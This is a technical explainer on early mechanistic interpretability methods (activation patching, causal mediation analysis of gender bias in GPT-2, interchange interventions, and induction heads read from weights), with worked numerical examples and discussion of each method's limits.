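# Activation patching, causal tracing and knowledge attribution: early methods for locating computations in language models

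## The parts of a transformer, and how swapping activations tests them

Activation patching, causal tracing and knowledge attribution are methods for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers developed these and several related methods between 2020 and 2023, mostly on small models such as BERT and GPT-2. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, whereas ordinary testing records only what those outputs are.

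The models in those experiments are far smaller than those in use in late 2026, and findings about them may not hold for newer models. The methods have lasted better, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still introduces activation patching first when it explains how to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. Some newer techniques approximate part of the model with a more readable substitute, then look for circuits in that.

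### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 and the models behind today's chat assistants are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can use information from earlier positions but not later ones.

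A transformer first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector from its embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

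The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains a group of attention heads followed by an MLP layer. If hₗ₋₁ stands for the residual stream as it enters layer l, the layer makes two additions:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

(The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each step.)

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It works in three steps:

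1. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a learned matrix to get a "query" vector. Two other matrices give a "key" vector and a "value" vector for the current position and each earlier one.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the vectors' length in dimensions, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. These are the attention weights.
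3. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, and a final matrix turns the sum into an update to the residual stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The heads in one layer work in parallel, and each adds its own update. Only attention heads move information between positions. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last position, where the token is "in", so anything it uses about the Eiffel Tower has to reach that position through attention heads.

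The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The neurons are the entries of the long vector after the nonlinear function. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which a neuron's input weights act as a pattern detector and its output weights are a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

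After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 4, then "Paris" is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as "Rome".

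Since every head and MLP layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of their outputs and the original embedding. Apart from the rescaling, each logit is therefore also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP layer. Ferrando and colleagues call the size of each term the direct logit attribution of that part. It takes little compute, but it leaves out the effects a part has through other parts. A head in layer 3 may have almost no direct effect on the logit for "Paris" and still supply information that the MLP layer in layer 10 depends on.

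### What it means to locate a computation

Here, a component is any part of the model that can be intervened on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or the residual stream at one layer and token position. Its activation is the value it takes while the model processes a particular input. Locating a computation means identifying the components responsible for a behaviour. A component is responsible if changing its activation would have changed the behaviour.

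Two older kinds of evidence do not meet that standard. One is the attention map, a picture of the attention weights. A head at the last position may put most of its weight on "Tower" even if the model did not get its answer from there. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and measured how the predictions changed. Higher weights went with larger effects in some ways, but there were many exceptions, and they called attention a noisy predictor of importance. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports a similar test that shuffled the weights at random. For many inputs on which the model had put a large weight on one word, shuffling barely changed the prediction. It did matter in some cases, such as recognizing diabetes from medical notes, probably because a few words there are strong indicators.

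Both of those studies are from 2019, but large modern models give a plainer example. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of all attention went to the first token, which is usually just a marker for the beginning of the text. In one Gemma 7B head they examined closely, this token also had the smallest value vector, so the head added next to nothing despite the very large attention weight. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the same pattern in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, where about 56% of attention in layers 4 to 11 went to the first position. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left that figure unchanged, but giving the first position the position vector of the second cut it to under 2%, so the attention map of such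 a model mostly reflects a token's position, whatever the token is.

The other kind of evidence comes from probing classifiers. Researchers train a separate classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's activations (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test for this difference, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained simple sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version they used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such model's activations with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50%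 for guessing.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the researchers started the same kind of model from random word vectors and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense was only 60.1%, compared with 83.7% for the pretrained vectors. These models were much simpler than transformers, but in a transformer too, a component's activation can encode a property without that information affecting the output.

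### The patching procedure

Researchers can directly test whether a component matters by changing its activation and observing the output. The oldest form of this test is ablation, which removes the component's contribution by replacing its activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation from another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most components.

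Zero and mean ablation are blunt tools. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model's activations carry the facts that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Removing a component damages its part in all of these at once. Activation patching asks a narrower question by comparing two prompts that differ in one chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the usual form:

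1. Clean run: run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour, and save the activations of all the components of interest.
2. Corrupted run: run it on an altered prompt that does not produce the behaviour, and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component then computes as usual from the new value.
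4. Compare the patched output with the corrupted one on some metric, and repeat for the next component.

The result is a map with one number per component, and each number requires one patched run. Testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on a pair of prompts therefore takes 144 runs. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to smaller ones.

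The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give three alternatives for the Colosseum prompt. Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while swapping with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt traces the language. Using two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for the city or the country traces which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves.

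Most of the studies below measure the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The subtraction cancels the effect of components that raise both logits equally, for instance by favouring city names in general. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, which suits a model whose components add their outputs to that stream. Probability changes less evenly, since adding 2 to one logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

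To compare results across prompts, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With LD for the logit difference:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A value below 0 means the component pushed the output away from the right answer.

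The procedure above copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. That direction is denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way. It copies a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to keep the behaviour. The two can give quite different answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with a small imaginary circuit in which component C produces the output from A and B:

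- Suppose C needs both A and B. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, and the same goes for B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both.
- Suppose C needs only one of them. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. Noising either one does nothing, because the other takes its place.

Real models contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Later replications found that the choice of metric and corruption can also change which components appear important.

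### A worked example

The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and that denoising one component, such as an MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, raises it from −4 to 2.

recovery = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

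Before the patch, "Rome" was about 55 times as probable as "Paris", and afterwards "Paris" was about 7 times as probable as "Rome". The patch copied only this one activation, so the activation must carry information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later parts of the model must use it. A probe could have shown only that the activation carries this information.

A high recovery score does not show that a component stores the fact. The component may pass on what earlier components computed, because its clean activation already reflects the clean activations of everything before it. In the extreme case, patching the residual stream after the last layer at the final position gives a recovery of 1 for any fact, since the logits depend on nothing else. A high score becomes informative when researchers compare it with the scores at earlier layers and other positions.

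Recoveries do not have to add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the component does three quarters of the work. Another component might also score 0.75. If the two are interchangeable, noising either one alone might have no effect. Components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as any that prepare the model to name a city, score near 0 even if the answer depends heavily on them.

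Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness of the logit difference, which is that it rises not only when the logit for "Paris" rises but also when the logit for "Rome" falls. A patch that broke the model and left all tokens equally likely would move the logit difference from −4 to 0, a recovery of 0.5. The result in the invented example is higher than that, so flattening alone cannot explain it, but the researcher should still check that the logit for "Paris" rose.

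A patched run also combines activations that would never normally occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that, across a wide range of methods, interventions often push activations away from those the network produces naturally. This may be harmless, but it can also make the model respond in a way it otherwise would not. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activation. This is another reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible. Published studies average over many pairs of prompts instead of relying on a single pair of landmarks, and even then their results apply only to the kinds of prompts they tested.

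### Overlapping names

Researchers use several names for this procedure, and not consistently. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda add resample ablation. Each name also has a narrower meaning. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding "causal tracing" because some authors use it for any denoising and others for one method that corrupts the prompt with random noise. The sections below distinguish the names as follows.

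| Name | Narrower meaning | Use below |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying a component's activation from one run into another | The general term, for both denoising and noising |
| Causal tracing | The 2022 method of Meng and colleagues: denoising, with random noise on the embeddings of the subject's tokens as the corruption | That method only |
| Interchange intervention | Swapping activations between inputs to test whether they match a variable in a simpler, higher-level algorithm | Tests of that kind only |
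| Resample ablation | Replacing an activation in a clean run with its value from another input | A form of noising |
| Causal mediation analysis | A framework from statistics that separates the total effect of a change from the indirect effect, the part that passes through one chosen component | Studies that measure effects in those terms |

"Ablation" is also used loosely. Ferrando and colleagues prefer "intervention" when the replacement comes from another input, because the component still has an activation, just a different one. Below, "ablation" has its broader and more common meaning, which includes replacing an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input.

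## Gender bias in GPT-2 (2020): measuring the effect of single heads and neurons

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They wanted to find the parts of GPT-2 that make it continue "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than "he".

The method's definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get them take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug includes the effect of this aspirin, which is the mediator. The natural direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The natural indirect effect is what would happen if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient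 the aspirin they would have taken with it.

Statisticians need extra assumptions to estimate direct and indirect effects in a clinical trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But researchers can run a language model on the same prompt repeatedly and set any component to any value. In the study by Vig and colleagues, a one-word change in the prompt corresponded to the drug, a component to the aspirin, and the pronoun to the outcome.

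### The three effects

The Professions dataset combines 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that", with 169 professions, which gives 2,873 prompts. For each prompt Vig and colleagues measured a ratio:

y = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

For "nurse", this ratio is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 means the model assigns more probability to the stereotypical pronoun. The ratio equals e raised to the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". The intervention replaces the profession with a gendered word that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman".

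Let z be the component under test, and let y(nurse; z from man) be the ratio on the nurse prompt when z has its activation from the man prompt. The three effects are:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man; z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse; z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The researchers averaged each effect over all prompts. If the behaviour of interest is the preference for "she", the run on the nurse prompt is the clean run, and the patch that measures the indirect effect is a noising patch.

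In the following example, the probabilities for the total effect come from Vig and colleagues, and the figures for the component are invented.

1. **Total effect.** On the nurse prompt "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. On the man prompt the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
2. **Natural indirect effect.** Run the nurse prompt, but give the component its activation from the man prompt. Suppose y rises from 0.14 to 0.21. The indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5.
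3. **Natural direct effect.** Run the man prompt, but hold the component at its activation from the nurse prompt. Suppose y is 8.73. The direct effect is 8.73/0.14 − 1, or about 61.4.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 61.9, well short of 92.6, even though this component multiplies the ratio by 1.5 in both runs and so adds the same 0.4 to the logit difference each time. The sum falls short because ratios multiply rather than add. The missing part is the product of the two effects (61.4 × 0.5, or about 30.7).

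Using differences instead of ratios would not always solve this. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect of the treatment is then zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works. Pearl proves that, with differences, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change (from treatment to no treatment). In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. GPT-2 is not linear, so its direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total.

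### Attention heads

To measure the effect of single attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts from two datasets, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which fits the nurse, and the anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he".

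The mediator was the head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, not its whole output, so the experiment measured changes in where a head takes information from but not in what it copies from there. The main results leave out prompts with a negative total effect and the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias prompts and raised the average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25, so the findings describe prompts on which the model showed the bias fairly clearly.

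The researchers tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights as a control. The last three columns give the average total effect on each dataset.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6 | 12 | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
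| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 116.0 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 12 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The effect mostly grew with model size on Winobias and Winogender, but not on Professions. In GPT-2 small, the average effect on Professions was 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones, a large difference that the overall average doesn't show.

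In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. The researchers then built a set of heads greedily, at each step adding the head that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six selected came from layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0). In the distilled, medium and large models, 6 to 8% of heads were enough on Winobias. Many of the other heads also had an effect, but they reduced the bias, so a small set without them can more easily match the effect of patching all heads.

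Among the top heads, head 10 in layer 5 attended to the stereotypical person, head 8 in layer 5 to the words after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other person. These descriptions come from attention maps, which are weaker evidence than the patching scores.

The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, both for the top ten heads in GPT-2 small and for all heads together. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the conference version of the study, calls this surprising for a nonlinear model. The sum is exact if patching a head changes y by the same amount in the "she" run as in the "he" run, apart from the sign. Vig and colleagues compared these two changes for every head and prompt, and a linear fit had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78.

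The effects on Winobias may be nearly additive partly because they are small. If two influences both raise the ratio and their effects multiply, then on a prompt with a total effect of 0.25, the sum of their separate effects would fall short of the total by at most about 0.014. The Winobias result is therefore weak evidence that larger effects, such as those on Professions, are also nearly additive.

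Newer studies also find bias in a minority of heads. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), which itself studies GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2, reports a 2025 result by Yang and colleagues that masking a small set of heads reduced measured bias with little loss of general performance. Masking a whole head may still remove too much. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) notes that a head that responds strongly to gendered pronouns may also keep track of pronouns in general, so its method subtracts only the part of the head's output that lies in a four-dimensional "bias subspace".

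### Single entries of the residual stream

Vig and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the individual entries of the residual stream after each layer (768 per layer in GPT-2 small), not the hidden units of MLP layers. They patched these neurons at the position of the profession, using the Professions dataset.

The entries with the strongest effects were in the word embedding and the output of the first layer, and effects rose slightly again in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of entries matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that top 4% were in the embedding and first layer.

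Some of this follows from the design. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so patching the embedding layer as a whole must produce the total effect in any model. By the later layers, attention heads have already copied information about the profession to other positions, which the patch does not change. When the researchers used "person" and "they" instead of a gendered word and pronoun, the effects were spread much more evenly across the layers, though they caution that the model may have treated "they" as a plural.

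Single entries had tiny effects. In GPT-2 small, their indirect effects added up to 4.0, while patching all the entries together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the entries work synergistically, but measuring effects as a ratio produces such a gap even if the entries don't interact. If 1,000 entries each raised y by 0.4%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but their joint effect would be about 53. For heads, whose effects were much smaller, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%.

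The findings carried over only partly to other models. A few heads also dominated in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models from 2019. In BERT-large, whether a few heads dominated depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. For individual neurons, none of the five non-GPT-2 models had exactly the same pattern across layers as GPT-2.

### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They changed the grammatical number of the subject, for instance from "author" to "authors", and measured the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and right verb forms. They used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, and larger models did not have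 larger effects.

When the subject and verb were next to each other, the indirect effects of single entries kept rising towards the last layers. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret these patterns as two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement.

Part of the contrast may have a simpler explanation. If the patch is at the subject's position, as it was at the profession's position in the earlier study, then an adjacent subject is also the last word of the prompt, and its residual stream feeds directly into the prediction. With a word in between, attention heads have to move the information out of that position before the last layer, so a patch at the top cannot affect the prediction.

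Sentence structures with similar syntax also shared more of their most important entries. Attention heads gave no consistent results, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of heads across structures as largely unexplored.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, arrived at the same operation by asking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The network's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single noun. For example, "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers", but the implication reverses without "not". A simple algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

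If a BERT model stores the relation between the nouns in one vector, replacing that vector with the one from another example should change the answer when the two relations differ and preserve it when they match. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. They tried 36 locations and chose the most promising, a vector in layer 3. There they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap gave the answer the algorithm predicts. Such groups would be extremely unlikely by chance, but even the largest covers under 4% of the dataset.

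An indirect effect measures how far the output moves, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether it moves to a predicted value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. If one location holds the sum of the first two, then overwriting it during a run on 1, 2 and 3 with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output from 6 to 12 (4 + 5 + 3). The size of that change alone would not identify what the location holds.

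When all such swaps match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model with the same cause-and-effect structure. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats mediation analysis as a special case of this framework. *PLOT* (2026) still uses interchange interventions to locate variables in networks.

### Scores without connections

Vig and colleagues scored each component separately, and each score covers every path from the component to the output. In GPT-2 small, head 6 in layer 4 and head 10 in layer 5 both had large indirect effects. The later head could be using what the earlier one adds to the residual stream, or the two could work separately. The heads' effects were nearly additive, which suggests that they work separately, but this does not show what each head receives or which later components use its output. Patching sets of heads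 measures their joint effect but does not show these connections either. Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of factual recall also used indirect effects to score locations without mapping the connections between them.

Pearl had already defined the effect of one variable on another along a single path. Suppose x affects z and w, z affects w and y, and w affects y. To measure only the effect that passes from x through z and then w to y, we can change x, compute the new z, compute w from the new z but the old x, and then compute y from the new w but the old z. Vig and colleagues called these path-specific effects a promising next step, and in 2022 researchers patched individual connections between GPT-2's heads.

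*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) describes such a route for gender bias in a newer model, found by scoring individual neurons instead of path-specific patching. Words such as "nurse" activate neurons in the lower MLP layers, attention heads carry this information to the last position, and neurons in deeper layers respond to it there.

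## Induction heads in small models (2021): reading a circuit from the weights

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out the connections between attention heads from a model's weights, whereas patching finds connections by running a model many times. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which continue repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B.

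### Two circuits in each head

Let Q, K, V and O be the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys, values and output, and let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. Leaving out the constant scaling, the attention score from position i to an earlier position j is:

score = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

Q and K affect the score only through their product. The same goes for V and O. If wᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, the head adds this vector at position i:

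output = O (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

Where a head attends thus depends on one matrix, QᵀK (called QK below), and what it copies depends on another, OV. Both are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, because queries, keys and values in these models have only 64 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues made the matrices readable by expressing them in terms of vocabulary tokens. Let E be the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix. The head's QK circuit is Eᵀ(QK)E, which gives an attention score for every pair of tokens. Its OV circuit is U(OV)E, which gives the effect of attending to a token on the logit of each token in the vocabulary.

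### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

A model with no layers can only compute UE, which predicts the next token from the current one. At best, it learns how often one token follows another, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

With one layer of attention, the residual stream at position i is the embedding plus the output of every head. Multiplying by U gives the logits. If tᵢ stands for the token at position i, written as a vector with a single 1, and h for a head:

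logits at i = UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ wʰᵢⱼ (U OVʰ E) tⱼ

This path expansion turns the model from a product of embedding, attention layer and unembedding into a sum in which each term follows one path from a token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, and each head has its own term. The formula again leaves out layer normalisation. If the attention weights are fixed at their values from an earlier run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

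Each head term involves three tokens: the one the head attends to, the current one and the predicted one. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram because other text can come between the first two tokens, as in "keep … in mind". They found the strongest skip-trigrams by looking for large entries in the two matrices, and most were some form of copying.

The split into two matrices also predicts a particular kind of error. The QK circuit relates "keep" to the current token ("in" or "at"), and the OV circuit relates "keep" to the predicted token ("mind" or "bay"), but neither relates all three tokens. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in the weights.

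For two layers, write H₁ and H₂ for the combined action of all heads in the first and second layer. Since each layer adds its output to the stream, the model is:

U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

With 12 heads in each of the two layers, there is 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer, for a total of 169. The second layer's attention scores need their own expansion, because both the query and the key can contain output from the first layer.

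### Query, key and value composition

A head in the second layer can use the output of a first-layer head in three ways. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries, and in key composition it changes the keys. Both affect where the later head attends. In value composition, the later head copies onward information that the earlier head has already moved, so the two behave like a single "virtual" head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

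Elhage and colleagues measured each kind from the weights. In the table below, 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of M's squared entries.

| Kind | Score | What it changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | ‖QK₂ᵀ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖) | Where it attends from the current position |
| Key composition | ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖) | Which earlier positions attract attention |
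| Value composition | ‖OV₂ OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ ‖OV₁‖) | What it copies |

Each ratio lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the later head reads nothing from the directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. Random matrices overlap a little by chance, so the researchers subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shape. The score depends only on the weights, so a high value means that two heads can interact strongly, but it doesn't show how often they do so on real text.

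In the published diagram of the two-layer model, only key composition was clearly above chance. It linked several second-layer heads to one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a nine-token text has A at positions 1 and 9 and B at position 2. The model should predict B next. Let a and b be the embeddings of A and B.

1. **The previous-token head shifts information forward.** At position 2, the first-layer head attends to position 1 and adds OV₁a to the residual stream. The stream at position 2 now contains b and a record that the preceding token was A.
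2. **The induction head finds the match.** At position 9, the second-layer head forms its query from a. Its score for position 2 includes the term aᵀ(QK₂ OV₁)a. For a position that follows some other token with embedding c, the corresponding term is aᵀ(QK₂ OV₁)c. If the combined matrix gives high values only when the two tokens are the same, position 2 gets by far the highest score.
3. **The induction head copies.** It attends to position 2 and adds OV₂b to the stream at position 9. The unembedding turns this into a higher logit for B.

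Suppose the score is 8 for position 2 and 0 for the other eight positions. The softmax then gives position 2 a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 8), or about 99.7%.

Without the shift in step 1, a head that matched the current token against earlier ones would find the first A and copy A. A standard one-layer model cannot perform this shift, because each key depends only on the token at its own position. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

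An induction head can repeat a name that never appeared in training because this algorithm does not rely on a stored list of which tokens follow which. A skip-trigram head, by contrast, depends on learned statistics about particular words.

### Checking the explanation

Attention patterns on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* had suggested the idea. To test it, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens repeated three times. The statistics of English don't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current one.

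The researchers also used the weights as a check. Copying requires an OV circuit in which tokens raise their own logits, and matching requires a key-composition term in which tokens score highest against themselves. Because these matrices are large, the researchers summarised them using eigenvalues. If a combination of tokens is an eigenvector of the OV circuit with a positive eigenvalue, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive for all the induction heads.

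The researchers considered whether this finding was circular, since they had selected these heads for their strong key composition. They argue that it was not, because strong key composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favour a positive OV circuit. Positive OV eigenvalues alone would not have identified induction heads, because 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model, which has no induction heads, also appeared to copy.

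Positive eigenvalues also do not prove that every token is copied. The matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues call the measure strong evidence and note that other measures, such as the diagonal entries, agreed with it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tested the mechanism by intervention. The Redwood team trained two-layer attention-only models and measured how much the loss rose when they ablated a head. They then replaced the head's attention scores with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Letting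 the rule also match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple algorithm accounts for most, but not all, of what the induction head does in these models.

### The error in the composition diagram

The composition diagram was wrong because of a bug in the software library that produced it. The library used shortcuts for multiplying large matrices of low rank. The products XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix. The library treated the Frobenius norm the same way, but the norms of XY and YX can differ. For example, if X has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and Y has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), then XY has norm 1 and YX has norm 0.

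As a result, the diagram measured how far the later head's query draws on the directions the earlier head writes to, which is narrower than composition in general. A previous-token head and an induction head match in this way, so their connection stood out while the bug filtered out other connections.

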